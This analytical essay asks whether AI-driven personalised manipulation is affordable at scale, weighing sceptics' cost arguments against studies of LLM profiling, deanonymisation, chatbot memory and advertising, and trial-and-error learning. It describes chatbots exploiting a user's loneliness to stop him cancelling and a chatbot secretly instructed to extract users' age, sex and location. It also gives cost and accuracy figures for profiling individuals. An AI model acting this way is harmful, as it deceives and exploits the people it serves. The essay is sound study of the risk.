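# Whether personalised manipulation by AI is practical at scale

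## The claim that manipulating people one by one costs too much

Personalised manipulation means trying to change what a particular person believes or does by using knowledge of them to deceive them or exploit a weakness. Confidence tricksters and cult recruiters have always done this. They worked slowly, one target at a time, which kept the practice small. Advertisers and political campaigns could reach millions, but only with messages written for a crowd or, at best, for groups within it.

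Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a different message for every reader and keep up a separate conversation with each. Some commentators therefore expect individual manipulation to become a mass practice. Others, including specialists in political communication, answer that it would still cost too much for what it achieves. Their argument is partly psychological, that people are hard to persuade, and partly financial.

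### Terms and borderline cases

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by giving reasons they can inspect and reject. The Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026) draws much the same line in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, and describes manipulation as forgoing that process by deceiving people. But exploiting someone's fear, exhaustion or need for approval can also bypass their judgement, without any false statement. From here on, "manipulation" therefore covers exploiting weaknesses as well as deception.

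Tailoring, or personalisation, means changing a message or conversation according to what the sender knows about the recipient. The recipient's profile is the set of stored or inferred facts that the sender uses. Per-user optimisation goes further by using the person's own past responses to choose what is most likely to work on them next. A charity that writes to pensioners about winter heating is tailoring. If its software records that one pensioner gave only after letters with a photograph, and so sends her another photograph, it is optimising for that user. Neither practice is manipulation in itself, and a good doctor does both.

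Tailored persuasion and manipulation are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. Suppose a widower asks a chatbot whether to join a walking club, and it replies, correctly, that members of such clubs often make friends. It chose that point over the health benefits because his earlier messages suggested he was lonely. This is tailored persuasion, since his loneliness bears on the decision, the club might relieve it, and he can weigh the claim and reject it. Now suppose he is deciding whether to keep paying for the chatbot, and it mentions his empty evenings because lonely people find it hard to end a friendly conversation. Every sentence may still be true, but the chatbot is now using his loneliness to make it harder for him to leave rather than to help him decide. A rough test is whether the argument would still persuade him if he knew why the chatbot had chosen it. This test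 can fail because some people recognise flattery and still give in to it.

A persuader who tells only selected truths may or may not be manipulating the listener. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) formalises the selection problem. A persuader holds a set of true facts F and wants a listener's belief in some event E to reach a threshold p. The persuader must find a subset R of F such that π(E | R) ≥ p, where π stands for the listener's probabilities. Because π differs between listeners, a subset that convinces one may not convince another, so the persuader may need to tailor the selection. Some withholding is plainly nefarious, as when a scientist omits evidence against a finding, but much of it is ordinary, since nobody has time to hear everything. Selection becomes deception when the persuader leads the listener to believe that the selected facts are the full picture.

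A flattering but honest running coach is a harder case. She praises a client because she knows he responds to praise, but the praise is accurate. As long as she also tells him when his form is poor, he can judge his progress and decide whether she is worth the fee. If she praises him mainly in the weeks when he is about to cancel, she exploits his need for approval, even though each compliment is true. The difference lies in how she decides when to praise him, which he does not see.

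Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) gives the case of a nurse who has told her employer's AI platform about her poor sleep, her burnout and the cost of her divorce. The hospital is short of staff and offers extra shifts at a reduced rate, and she asks the chatbot whether to take them. Her unpaid bills are a legitimate reason to accept, but also the argument most likely to overcome her exhaustion. Someone reading the transcript would find it almost impossible to tell whether the system raised them for her benefit or the hospital's.

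Most of the available experiments measure persuasion, or at least do not separate it from manipulation. Their costs apply well enough to manipulation, because reaching a person and talking to them costs about the same whatever the intent, but their success rates may not. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) points to early evidence that models persuade largely by supplying facts and counterarguments. In one experiment it cites, a model that sharply reduced belief in false conspiracy theories did not reduce belief in a true one, the CIA's MK Ultra programme. Honest cases may be easier to make. The paper adds that a model can also cherry-pick facts for a dubious position, and it leaves open how closely persuasiveness follows accuracy.

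### Five premises

Spelled out, the objection from cost runs as follows:

1. The manipulator must know the person: their circumstances, worries and habits.
2. The manipulator must find out by trial what works on that person.
3. Someone must hold the conversation, for as long as it takes.
4. The manipulator must reach the person and get their attention.
5. The gain over sending everyone the same message must repay all of this.

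When people did all the work, most of these items required paying someone. Campaigns have long addressed groups with a shared interest or similar age, but individual messages for every voter were, as Simon and Altay put it, "far too costly".

The objection holds if any one cost is prohibitive, so refuting it requires showing that a single actor can afford every cost. This matters because costs differ between actors. A foreign propagandist has to buy people's attention and guess what they are like, whereas a company with a popular chatbot already has its users' attention and the messages they write.

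### The sceptics, from 2023 to 2026

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) give the fullest statement of the objection. They argue that fears of generative AI making misinformation more plentiful, better made and more personal are all overblown, mainly because the bottleneck is reaching people rather than writing the content. In their view, having a model write a message does not improve the systems that deliver it to a chosen person. They add that attention is finite and that most people see little misinformation anyway.

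*Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, a post on AI as Normal Technology, summarises the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan's position that generative AI reduces the cost of disinformation for bad actors but gives them no new capabilities. A reader objected in the comments that a model can also keep interacting with each recipient. This objection is fair, because the bottleneck argument was designed for one-way messages such as leaflets, and a conversation does more than deliver such messages at a lower cost.

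Simon, Altay and Mercier also argued that models "do not hold direct information about users themselves", which severely limits how personal their output can be. They added that the evidence on political advertising matched to personality shows effects that are small at best and depend on context. They considered relationships only in a footnote, where they wrote that chatbots might befriend people at scale and then feed them misinformation, but that this was "entirely speculative".

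The claim about user information was true of the systems of 2023 but no longer holds. By July 2025, Simon and Altay themselves reported that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini had begun to remember users' preferences, and that models could guess a person's location and occupation from public posts. The commercial motive to collect such information has also grown. According to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), OpenAI's search feature of late 2024 and its browser of October 2025 started a race to collect behavioural data for advertising.

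The footnote on relationships is also out of date, though less so. Two years later, Simon and Altay included the subject among the six arguments they examined at length. They accept that some users form emotional bonds with chatbots, but regard those users as outliers for now and expect their number to grow. They consider it unproven that anyone can use such bonds to influence people on a large scale.

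Simon and Altay's 2025 essay on elections adds to the original case by describing several other obstacles. Data on individual voters is patchy, noisy and often out of date, and the rules on collecting it vary by country. AI firms may hold better data, but Simon and Altay think outsiders are unlikely to get access to it. A personalised message would also have to reach voters either through a chatbot's answers, which no AI company had then said it would open to political parties, or through existing platforms, where it costs as much to place as any other message. And campaigns leave unused much of the targeting they could already afford. Most of their targeted spending relies on a single criterion such as gender, and strategists often overrule their models on gut feeling.

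This argument rests on evidence that attempts to persuade people rarely work. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on how Americans voted in general elections. In another study, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. Commercial advertising is only slightly more effective. Spending 1 per cent more on it typically raises sales by about 0.1 per cent.

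This is strong evidence about advertisements and short contacts, but weaker evidence about long conversations. A vote in a general election is also unusually hard to change, because voters have party loyalties and hear many competing messages. Neither protects a decision to renew a subscription or send money to a new acquaintance. Poor data and closed platforms hold back outsiders more than the company that runs the assistant, which already has the records and the conversation. Simon and Altay concede that manipulation by the companies themselves "cannot be ruled out", and they look to regulation and public backlash to restrain it. That may be a good reason to expect restraint, but it doesn't support the claim that manipulation costs too much.

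By September 2026 Simon had conceded more. He writes that persuasion is now, at least in theory, "dirt cheap" because it needs fewer people to carry it out. He cites an estimate that persuading a voter with a language model costs less than traditional campaigning, even after paying for reach. He thinks it is still difficult to get someone's attention and then shift a view they already have.

The premise that a person must hold the conversation is therefore much weaker, and experimental evidence supports Simon's concession. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared conversational AI with skilled and highly incentivised people. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462* that the AI systems were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations for Save the Children. However, the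 researchers supplied the audience, so the result doesn't show how much it would cost to get people into a conversation.

### The opposite expectation

*Risks from AI persuasion*, a post on the forum LessWrong from around 2021, draws a different forecast from the same facts about human stubbornness. It accepts that existing methods of mass influence are weak, and suggests this is because our ancestors lived among people who tried to manipulate them, so evolution should have left few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to change our behaviour in a short exchange. But it argues that what persuasion has mainly lacked so far is personalised interaction time. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do. If people spend hours a week with AI companions, tutors and assistants, those systems could have a large effect even if they are no better at persuasion than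 a charismatic human.

The post sketches two such systems. After some months, a companion bot would have about as much influence over its user as a charismatic and opinionated partner. An assistant bot would earn trust by being right about things the user can check, and the user would then rely on it for things they can't check. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, also raises the possibility that people who treat these systems as colleagues or romantic partners will come to defer to them.

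With $100 million, a developer could pay people $20 an hour to talk to the system and report their opinions afterwards. At ten minutes a conversation, that would buy 30 million examples. The post gives the companion and the assistant a 30 per cent chance each of becoming technically possible, with roughly that much money, at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning. It gives a 15 per cent chance to a system so persuasive that people would trust it above other sources even after a warning. The post calls all of these "very made-up numbers".

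Both sides use romantic partners as evidence. The LessWrong post treats a spouse's influence as a guide to what an AI companion might achieve, though it says data is hard to find. Simon and Altay cite data showing that couples resemble each other politically mostly because people choose partners who already agree with them, and that later convergence is modest and owes little to argument. The sceptics have the stronger case on political opinion. Their evidence is less relevant to money, health or how someone spends an evening, where partners plainly do affect each other's choices.

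The two camps disagree less than they appear to about what is scarce, because attention, in Simon's account, and interaction time, in the LessWrong post, both amount to hours of a person's time. An outsider has to compete for those hours, whereas an assistant's users give them without being asked because they want help with something.

### Cost per changed decision

A single sum puts all five premises on one line:

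cost per changed decision = (reach + profile + shared training cost ÷ number of users + conversation) ÷ share of people changed

Reach is the cost of getting one person to see a message or begin a conversation. Profile is the cost of finding out about that person. Training is the cost of building a system that has learned what works; the developer pays it once and spreads it over everyone the system talks to. Conversation is mostly the cost of inference, the computing needed to produce the model's side of the exchange. The share of people changed is the fraction of those contacted who decide differently as a result.

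The cost of training per user falls as the number of users grows. A developer who spends $1 million on training spends 10 cents per user with 10 million users. With 10,000 users, the cost is $100 each, which would make most schemes too expensive. The $100 million programme in the LessWrong post would cost $10 per user with 10 million users and $1 with 100 million.

The number of decisions changed, by which the cost is divided, matters even more and is easy to get wrong. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that a chatbot's effect should be compared with whatever people would have been doing otherwise. Suppose five customers in a hundred buy something after talking to a chatbot, and four of them would have bought it anyway. The chatbot changed only one decision in a hundred, so each changed decision costs five times as much as each sale. The near-zero effects in the election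 studies are also a serious obstacle, because even a small cost per person becomes a very large cost per changed decision when almost no one's decision changes.

The formula also separates two questions that people in the debate tend to treat as one: whether a one-to-one conversation is worth its cost, and whether tailoring it is worth the extra cost. In the invented figures below, an untailored conversation costs 5 cents and changes 1.8 per cent of people. Tailoring adds 5 cents for the profile and 10 cents for training, and raises the share to 2 per cent.

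| Cost of reach | Conversation | Cost per person | Cost per changed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Generic | $0.05 | $2.78 |
| Free | Tailored | $0.20 | $10 |
| $1 | Generic | $1.05 | $58 |
| $1 | Tailored | $1.20 | $60 |
| $10 | Generic | $10.05 | $558 |
| $10 | Tailored | $10.20 | $510 |

Tailoring costs an extra 15 cents per person for an extra 0.2 percentage points, or $75 for each additional changed decision, regardless of what it costs to reach people. When each contact costs $10, this is much cheaper than finding more people, which costs $558 per changed decision. The high cost of reaching people, the sceptics' main point, therefore makes a small gain from tailoring more valuable to anyone who can afford to contact people at all. A company that can reach its users for free already spends almost nothing per changed decision on generic conversations, but it has a limited number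 of users, so it would pay for tailoring whenever one more changed decision is worth over $75 to it.

Both camps have failed to separate the effect of personalisation from the other effects of using AI. Daily Maverick reports that personalised content is 65 per cent more persuasive than "messages from humans or from non-personalised AI", a figure that combines the advantage of using a machine with the advantage of tailoring. Simon, Altay and Mercier cited weak results from targeted advertisements as a reason to doubt personalised AI, although advertisements cannot reply to people. Simon's 2026 article separates the two effects. In the large British experiment he describes, conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than static messages, depending on the model, while personalising the answers added little. The personalisation was based on participants' attitudes and demographics,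 which is much less information than an assistant can gather over months of use.

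## What must be known about a person, and what it costs to find out

People who object that personalised manipulation would cost too much assume that information about each person is expensive. The price depends on the source. Data brokers sell records about named individuals, and anyone can scrape public posts. A language model can infer facts from those posts that their writers never stated. Companies that run chatbots also have what users tell them about their jobs, illnesses and quarrels while asking for help.

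Personal records cost little to buy from data brokers. For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (2023), Sherman, Barton and colleagues at Duke University bought records on named American service members for as little as 12 cents each. But these records are the kind of patchy, dated material that Simon and Altay complain of. A broker may know that a man is 58, owns his house and has diabetes, but not that he has just fallen out with his daughter.

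### Facebook likes and Cambridge Analytica

Researchers were inferring character from easily obtained data well before chatbots existed. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) trained a statistical model on the Facebook likes of about 58,000 volunteers to predict their survey answers and personality test results. From likes alone, the model distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85 per cent of cases. It also predicted openness to experience, one of the "Big Five" personality traits, with a correlation of about 0.4.

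Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, tried to sell this kind of inference to campaigns. The psychologist Aleksandr Kogan supplied it with data from a Facebook personality quiz. Roughly 270,000 people installed the quiz, and because Facebook then let apps collect data on users' friends, Kogan obtained data on up to 87 million people. His methods of collecting it caused a scandal in March 2018. The case showed that someone could profile a large share of an electorate at modest cost, but nobody has shown that the profiles changed votes. Britain's Information Commissioner, whose staff examined the firm's servers, reported in 2020 that the firm's methods were mostly standard and that some people inside the company doubted their accuracy.

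Better evidence that such targeting works came from Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*. They ran three Facebook campaigns that reached over 3.5 million people. They selected people who liked pages associated with, for example, extraversion or introversion, because Facebook does not let advertisers select people by personality. Advertisements that matched the audience's presumed personality drew up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases. But in the campaign for a beauty retailer, only 390 of the roughly 3.1 million people who saw an advertisement bought something, or about one in 8,000.

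Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected that these were not proper experiments. An advertiser picks the audience, but Facebook's software decides who within it sees each advertisement, favouring people likely to respond. The matched and mismatched versions may therefore have reached different kinds of people, which could account for some of the gap in sales. Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's software was very unlikely to explain their results. But because people were not randomly assigned to the advertisements, the size of the effect remains uncertain. The campaigns also sorted people into large groups by what they liked, so we can learn little from them about what a detailed profile of one person is worth.

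### How a model infers traits from ordinary text

Kosinski's model could learn only from people who had supplied both their likes and their test answers. A language model doesn't need such a dataset, because its general training has already exposed it to how people of different ages, places and trades write. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about an intersection where he always gets stuck waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 connected the unusual phrase with a traffic manoeuvre used particularly in Melbourne, and named the city.

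Most clues are weaker than that, and the model has to combine them. The logic is that of Bayes' rule:

odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of clue 1 × strength of clue 2 × ...

The strength of a clue is how much more common it is among people with the trait than among people without it. Suppose one forum user in ten is a student, which makes the odds 1 to 9. If someone's posts contain three details that are each three times as common among students as among other users, the odds rise to 27 to 9, a probability of 75 per cent. A model does not do this calculation explicitly. Real clues also overlap (a deadline and a shared flat may both follow from being a student), so the true figure would be lower.

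Age and income can be inferred in the same way. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) mentions references to part-time work, rent pressure, university deadlines and budgeting habits, each of which looks harmless by itself. Mood, however, changes. A model can recognise despair in a post from last March, but that is a poor guide to how the writer feels tonight. The main tests of inference from text cover stable facts such as age and occupation, so their accuracy figures do not apply to mood.

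Deleting explicit personal details from posts helps less than one would expect. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit posts in their study through a commercial anonymiser that removed places, ages, organisations and dates. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell only from about 86 per cent to about 55 per cent, because local slang and habits remained in the text.

The useful clues are also few. Khan and colleagues built a profiler that records which posts support each guess. For real Reddit users, it cited a median of about 3 per cent of a person's posts. A model given only those posts still got 51.9 per cent of the traits right, against 7.5 per cent with the same number of random posts. A human investigator would have to read the whole history to find the useful posts, and that reading is most of what made profiling expensive.

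### Accuracy and price

Staab and colleagues tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles. Human labellers first read the profiles and recorded what they could of eight traits: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. Unlike the models, the labellers could use search engines and see which forum each comment came from. GPT-4's first guess matched their labels 85.5 per cent of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2 per cent of the time. It did best on sex (97.8 per cent) and worst on income (62.5 per cent).

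The human labelling took 112 hours, which Staab and colleagues valued at about $2,250. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20. Each profile therefore cost $4.33 with human labellers and just under 4 cents with GPT-4. At those rates, profiling a million people would cost about $38,000 with the model instead of $4.3 million. But the profiles were short, and neither figure includes the cost of collecting the posts.

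The accuracy figure should be read more cautiously than the price. Staab and colleagues scored the models only on traits the labellers were fairly certain of, 1,066 in all, or about two of the eight for each person. GPT-4 therefore recovered, on average, fewer than two confirmed traits per profile. The researchers also chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. The labellers' judgements served as the correct answers, so if a person's posts misled the labellers and the model in the same way, the model was marked correct.

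They withheld the profiles to protect the people in them. *SPARC* (2026), which introduces a later dataset for such tests, describes finding suitable data as a central challenge in the field. Khan and colleagues recently reran Staab's method with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and it recovered 88.7 per cent of the same eight traits from synthetic profiles. On 208 real Reddit users who had declared their own age and sex, it scored 92.1 per cent, although it failed altogether on seven people whose histories were too long for it. This partly answers the worry about labels, because the users supplied the correct answers themselves, but only for age and sex. Khan and colleagues also counted an age range as correct if it contained the person's age.

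Staab and colleagues found that the companies' safeguards did little to prevent profiling in 2023. Google's models refused 10.7 per cent of the profiling requests, the highest rate of any provider, and Meta's and OpenAI's refused none. A profiler also does not always need the largest model. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models in the same family usually infer more, but that a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model beat a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

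A profile can hold far more than eight traits. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) let their system record anything personal it found, and it collected an average of 86 attributes per Reddit user, including health conditions and relationships. In one case it treated a remark about fitting into a small sports car as a clue to the writer's height. They estimate that the system worked over 120 times faster than human profilers, at one-fiftieth of the cost. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 attributes and found that the posts supported nearly all of them, but they did not check whether the attributes were true of the people themselves.

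Attaching a real name to an anonymous account costs more, because the system has to search the web. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn pages, removed the identifying details, and had an AI agent try to identify them. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at $1 to $4 per profile, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name. Lermen and colleagues warn that most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify. Many manipulators could avoid this expense, since they can write to an account without knowing who owns it. They need the name only to add a data broker's records or reach the person somewhere else.

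For people who write a lot online, a model may already have done some of this work during training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 single comments by very active Reddit users, with no web access and no list of candidates. It named the right account for 69 per cent of the comments. The result depends on the model already knowing of the writer. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, named the author of fewer than 2 per cent of texts by people it rated as unknown to it. A model that recognises an account also does not necessarily know its owner's circumstances. For most people, a profiler still has to obtain their text.

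### What people tell chatbots, and what the companies keep

Chatbot companies receive that text without asking for it. Zaman and Garimella collected complete ChatGPT histories from consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan for *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026). Of 1.24 million messages, 34.5 per cent contained personal information. Users wrote about their work, education and habits and, in about one message in 25, their state of mind, but they seldom stated their age or sex. Disclosures continued throughout the histories, so a company's record of a user gets fuller and stays current.

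A chat history is the best source for only some traits. For 212 of the Indian users, Zaman and Garimella compared it with the same person's Google and YouTube records, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Google searches revealed more about income, and YouTube searches more about religion. Chats were the best guide to education (0.78) and voting preference (0.52), but the voting score is still low, which matters for anyone who hopes to manipulate elections.

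A chatbot can also steer a conversation to draw out personal information. Staab and colleagues simulated this by giving a chatbot a hidden instruction to discover its user's location, age and sex, and instructing simulated users not to reveal them. The chatbot guessed correctly 59.2 per cent of the time overall. This is weaker than it sounds, because it was right about sex only 67.9 per cent of the time, and a coin toss would be right half the time. Real users who trust an assistant have less reason to withhold such details.

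A company can use all this later only if it stores it. OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, at first for particular details such as a user's preferences. On 10 April 2025 it announced that ChatGPT could also draw on a user's past conversations. Users can switch both functions off.

Meta went further, announcing on 1 October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the content and advertisements they see on its platforms. It said it would not use conversations about sensitive subjects, including religion, health, politics and sexual orientation, for advertising. The initial launch excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

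OpenAI started showing advertisements to American users in February 2026, and Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is taking ads into image generation* reports that they reached 31 European countries in late August. They appear on the free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that OpenAI's privacy policy for the EU distinguishes two kinds of advertisement. Personalised advertisements are based on account data, usage and earlier chats, and require the user's consent. Generic ones are based on the current chat, location, time of day and type of device, and don't require consent. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) says that past chats and memories play no part, which fits only the generic kind.

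Advertisers on ChatGPT learn very little about its users. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo describes an email in which OpenAI told users that advertisers cannot see their chats, history or memory and receive only totals such as views and clicks. The email also said that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. However, advertisers can use profiles they already have. According to The Insider's *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей*, which relays tests by the American outlet 404 Media, they can upload email addresses and phone numbers for OpenAI to match with accounts. OpenAI will show an advertisement to such a list only if it finds more than 25,000 matches, so an outsider can target a purchased list but not one person.

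OpenAI itself is in a different position. Digital Trends reports that before placing an advertisement, the company's software checks whether the conversation is sensitive or the user emotionally vulnerable. The check is meant to protect users, and independent firms are due to check how the rules are applied. But it also identifies when a user is vulnerable, which is the information a manipulator would most want. Only policy prevents other uses of that information, and policy changes fast. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the advertising rules between March and August.

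### The GoLaxy documents

The clearest public case of profiling named individuals for political influence is that of GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In August 2025 Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University published an account of leaked company documents, which indicate that GoLaxy had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders. The documents also describe influence work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan.

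The more alarming part is a system meant to build a psychological profile of a target, write content to suit it and deliver that content through convincing false personas that adapt as they go. The evidence for this system is mostly GoLaxy's own descriptions of it, and a company seeking government contracts has reason to exaggerate. The documents do not show that GoLaxy had run a campaign against the Americans in its files, and they contain no measurement of whether the system changed anyone's mind. GoLaxy denied the account and said its products rely mainly on open-source data.

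The American files are weak evidence about cost. At the labelling cost in Staab and colleagues' study, people could produce 2,000 basic profiles for under $9,000. Governments have long kept files on foreign legislators and could always afford to. Profiling millions of ordinary voters in the same way would be new, but the documents do not establish that GoLaxy had done it.

### From a trait to a reason to act

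Knowing someone's age and job reveals little about their character, which psychological targeting depends on. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites two studies in which GPT models inferred personality from people's writing. The results correlated with the writers' own questionnaire answers at between 0.25 and 0.40, and in one study the model's stated confidence was a poor indicator of its accuracy. If both measures follow a bell curve, correlations of that size mean the model would place a person on the correct side of the average 58 to 63 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

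Experiments can hide this weakness by measuring personality directly. Researchers at the University of Bristol argue in Scientific American's *Political Ads Tailored to Voters’ Personalities Could Transform the Electoral Landscape* that generative AI has made psychological targeting much cheaper, and suggest that advertisers could infer personality from Facebook likes. But participants in their own study filled in a questionnaire. A campaign that relied on likes or posts would have much less accurate information about personality.

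Even accurate information about a person may not help a manipulator choose a message. Suppose a seller of dubious investments learns that a woman is 70, widowed and has savings. He knows that she is worth approaching, but not whether she would respond to fear of inflation or to the thought of leaving something to her grandchildren. Two women with identical profiles may differ on this. Tailoring a message to a trait helps only if people with the trait respond best to one message and people without it to another. Chatbot conversations sometimes reveal what would move a particular person, which brokers' records and old forum posts rarely do. For example, a man who asks a chatbot how to tell his family that he has lost his job has revealed what he is afraid of.

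Wrong guesses about a person can lose decisions the sender would otherwise have won. Suppose a well-matched message gains one extra decision per hundred people and a mismatched one loses one. A profile that is right 60 per cent of the time then yields 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 extra decisions per hundred, a fifth of what perfect knowledge would yield. If a mismatched message loses two decisions per hundred, the result is −0.2, and the sender would have done better to send everyone the same message. *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2013) found that voters who received appeals meant for another group penalised the candidate enough to cancel the gains from targeting.

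Such mistakes are more common for some groups than others. Zaman and Garimella removed explicit self-descriptions from their ChatGPT histories and asked an open model, Llama 3.3, to guess who the users were. It misidentified half of the women as men, often because they had asked technical questions, and correctly identified nobody over 45. A woman addressed as a young man would immediately see that the sender had guessed wrong. The sender can avoid this by using the guess only to choose which subject to raise, since a wrong choice would look like an ordinary irrelevant message. A chatbot can avoid the problem more simply by asking her.

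## How many interactions it takes to learn what works on one person

The second premise of the objection from cost is that a manipulator must find out by trial what works on each person. A profile often doesn't show this, so the manipulator might try two appeals on the same person and keep the one that works better. But learning from one person's responses alone takes far longer than one might expect, which makes this the strongest part of the objection.

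### Comparing two approaches on one person

Suppose a fitness app tests whether one man is more likely to take a walk after an encouraging message or a blunt one. It sends him one or the other at random each day. Whether he walks also depends on the weather, his work and his mood, so a single day provides very little evidence about which message works better.

Let δ be the true difference between the two approaches, and σ the standard deviation of results from one trial to the next. The number of trials needed depends on the ratio d = δ/σ. After n trials of each approach, the app compares the two averages. The difference between them has a standard error of σ√(2/n), which is how far it typically falls from δ.

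By convention, researchers accept a gap as real if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors, which limits false alarms to 5 per cent. For a real difference to pass that test 80 per cent of the time, it must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all:

δ = 2.8 × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of trials needed for each approach:

n = 2 × 2.8² ÷ d² ≈ 16/d²

Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of trials.

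| Success rates of the two approaches | d | Trials of each | Total time at one a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 0.87 | 21 | 6 weeks |
| 60% and 50% | 0.2 | 400 | 2.2 years |
| 55% and 50% | 0.1 | 1,600 | 8.8 years |
| 2% and 1% | 0.08 | 2,400 | 13 years |

The last row is the most relevant to selling, where most attempts fail. One approach succeeds twice as often as the other, but establishing this would take 13 years of daily attempts on the same customer.

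The person's time and patience are a bigger obstacle than money, because a manipulator cannot buy more of them. Holding 800 conversations takes two years and, at 5 cents each, costs $40.

A manipulator can accept weaker evidence than a scientist. Suppose the app tries each of the two messages 50 times and keeps whichever did better. If the true success rates are 60 and 50 per cent, it will pick the better message about 84 per cent of the time, after 100 days instead of 800. But the gain is small, because choosing at random would give an average success rate of 55 per cent, and the 100 days of testing raise that only to about 58 per cent.

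### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that every trial starts afresh. This is roughly true of walking, which a person can decide to do again tomorrow, but not of beliefs. If an argument convinces someone on Monday that a vaccine is safe, the system can't test a second argument on the same doubt on Tuesday. It would have to try its approaches on different beliefs and assume that whatever worked on one will work on the next.

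People also change while the test is running. *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity* describes a six-week trial of HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks. Its suggestions raised step counts by 24 per cent on average, but mostly near the beginning. If an app took two years to compare two messages, the user might tire of the better one long before the comparison finished. Designers can allow for this by giving recent responses more weight, but they then learn less from older responses when they already have too little data.

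Each failed attempt can also make the next one harder. *IntelligentPooling* (Tomkins, Liao and colleagues, 2020) points out that health apps that send too many prompts risk users ignoring the prompts or deleting the app. Those users installed the app because they wanted its help. The target of a fraud has no such reason to be patient and may block the sender after one clumsy appeal.

The second premise is therefore correct for anyone who starts with no knowledge and learns only from the target. But human con artists often succeed within a few conversations because they have practised on other people, and a computer system can also draw on other people's responses.

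### What a system can observe

Any system that learns by trial and error needs to know whether each trial succeeded. A company can record clicks, purchases, ratings, replies and how long someone stays online. It mostly can't observe what the person now believes, how they vote in a secret ballot, or whether they regret a purchase six months later. A chatbot can ask, but some people say they agree just to be polite or end the conversation.

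Even visible behaviour may have causes other than the message. *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention* (Kaptein and van Halteren, 2012) gives the example of a digital coach that prompts someone to run for 30 minutes. Fourteen hours later, the person runs for 20 minutes. The prompt may have partly worked, or the person may have been going to run anyway.

Systems therefore tend to learn from whatever is easy to record, which may not be what their owners want to change. *Evaluation of computer-tailored motivational messaging in a health promotion context*, a randomised trial published in 2019, found that adapting messages to people improved their attitudes to the messages but did not necessarily change their longer-term behaviour. Most earlier research had measured only the immediate reaction, and by that measure such messages would have looked successful.

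The time needed also depends on how often the outcome occurs. A monthly subscription gives the company 12 renewal decisions a year, so 800 trials would take 67 years. The company can observe many times a day whether the user replies to a message. A system will therefore learn how to get replies long before it learns how to get renewals, and the two may require different approaches.

The need for feedback limits some manipulators much more than others. A fraudster knows whether the victim has paid, and a chatbot company knows whether a user has cancelled. A propagandist who wants to change votes gets almost no usable feedback on any individual, which is another reason to take the sceptics more seriously on elections than on commerce.

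### What other people's responses add

Pooled learning means using data from many people to estimate what will work on one. Its simplest use is finding which approach works better on average. A company whose users hold ten million conversations a day collects 800 in about seven seconds. It can then use the better approach on everyone, including people it has never spoken to.

Using the approach that works better on average takes little effort, but it isn't personalised and can backfire on some people. Kaptein and Eckles (2012), in *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion*, asked 179 students to rate science-fiction novels, some of them accompanied by appeals to authority, popularity or scarcity. Appeals to popularity raised the ratings on average, but the researchers estimated that these appeals lowered ratings for 41 per cent of the students. This is probably an overestimate, because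 each student saw only two such appeals. The negative effect was statistically significant for only 13 per cent.

In a second experiment, 70 other students rated 18 books over three weekly sessions. The differences between students persisted from week to week, so passing moods could not explain them. Personality measures explained only a small part of the variation. A bookseller would have learned more about which appeal to use from a student's past responses than from a personality test. However, the students gave these ratings for course credit, and the experiments don't show how much more they would have bought if appeals had been matched to them.

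### Recognising a known type of person

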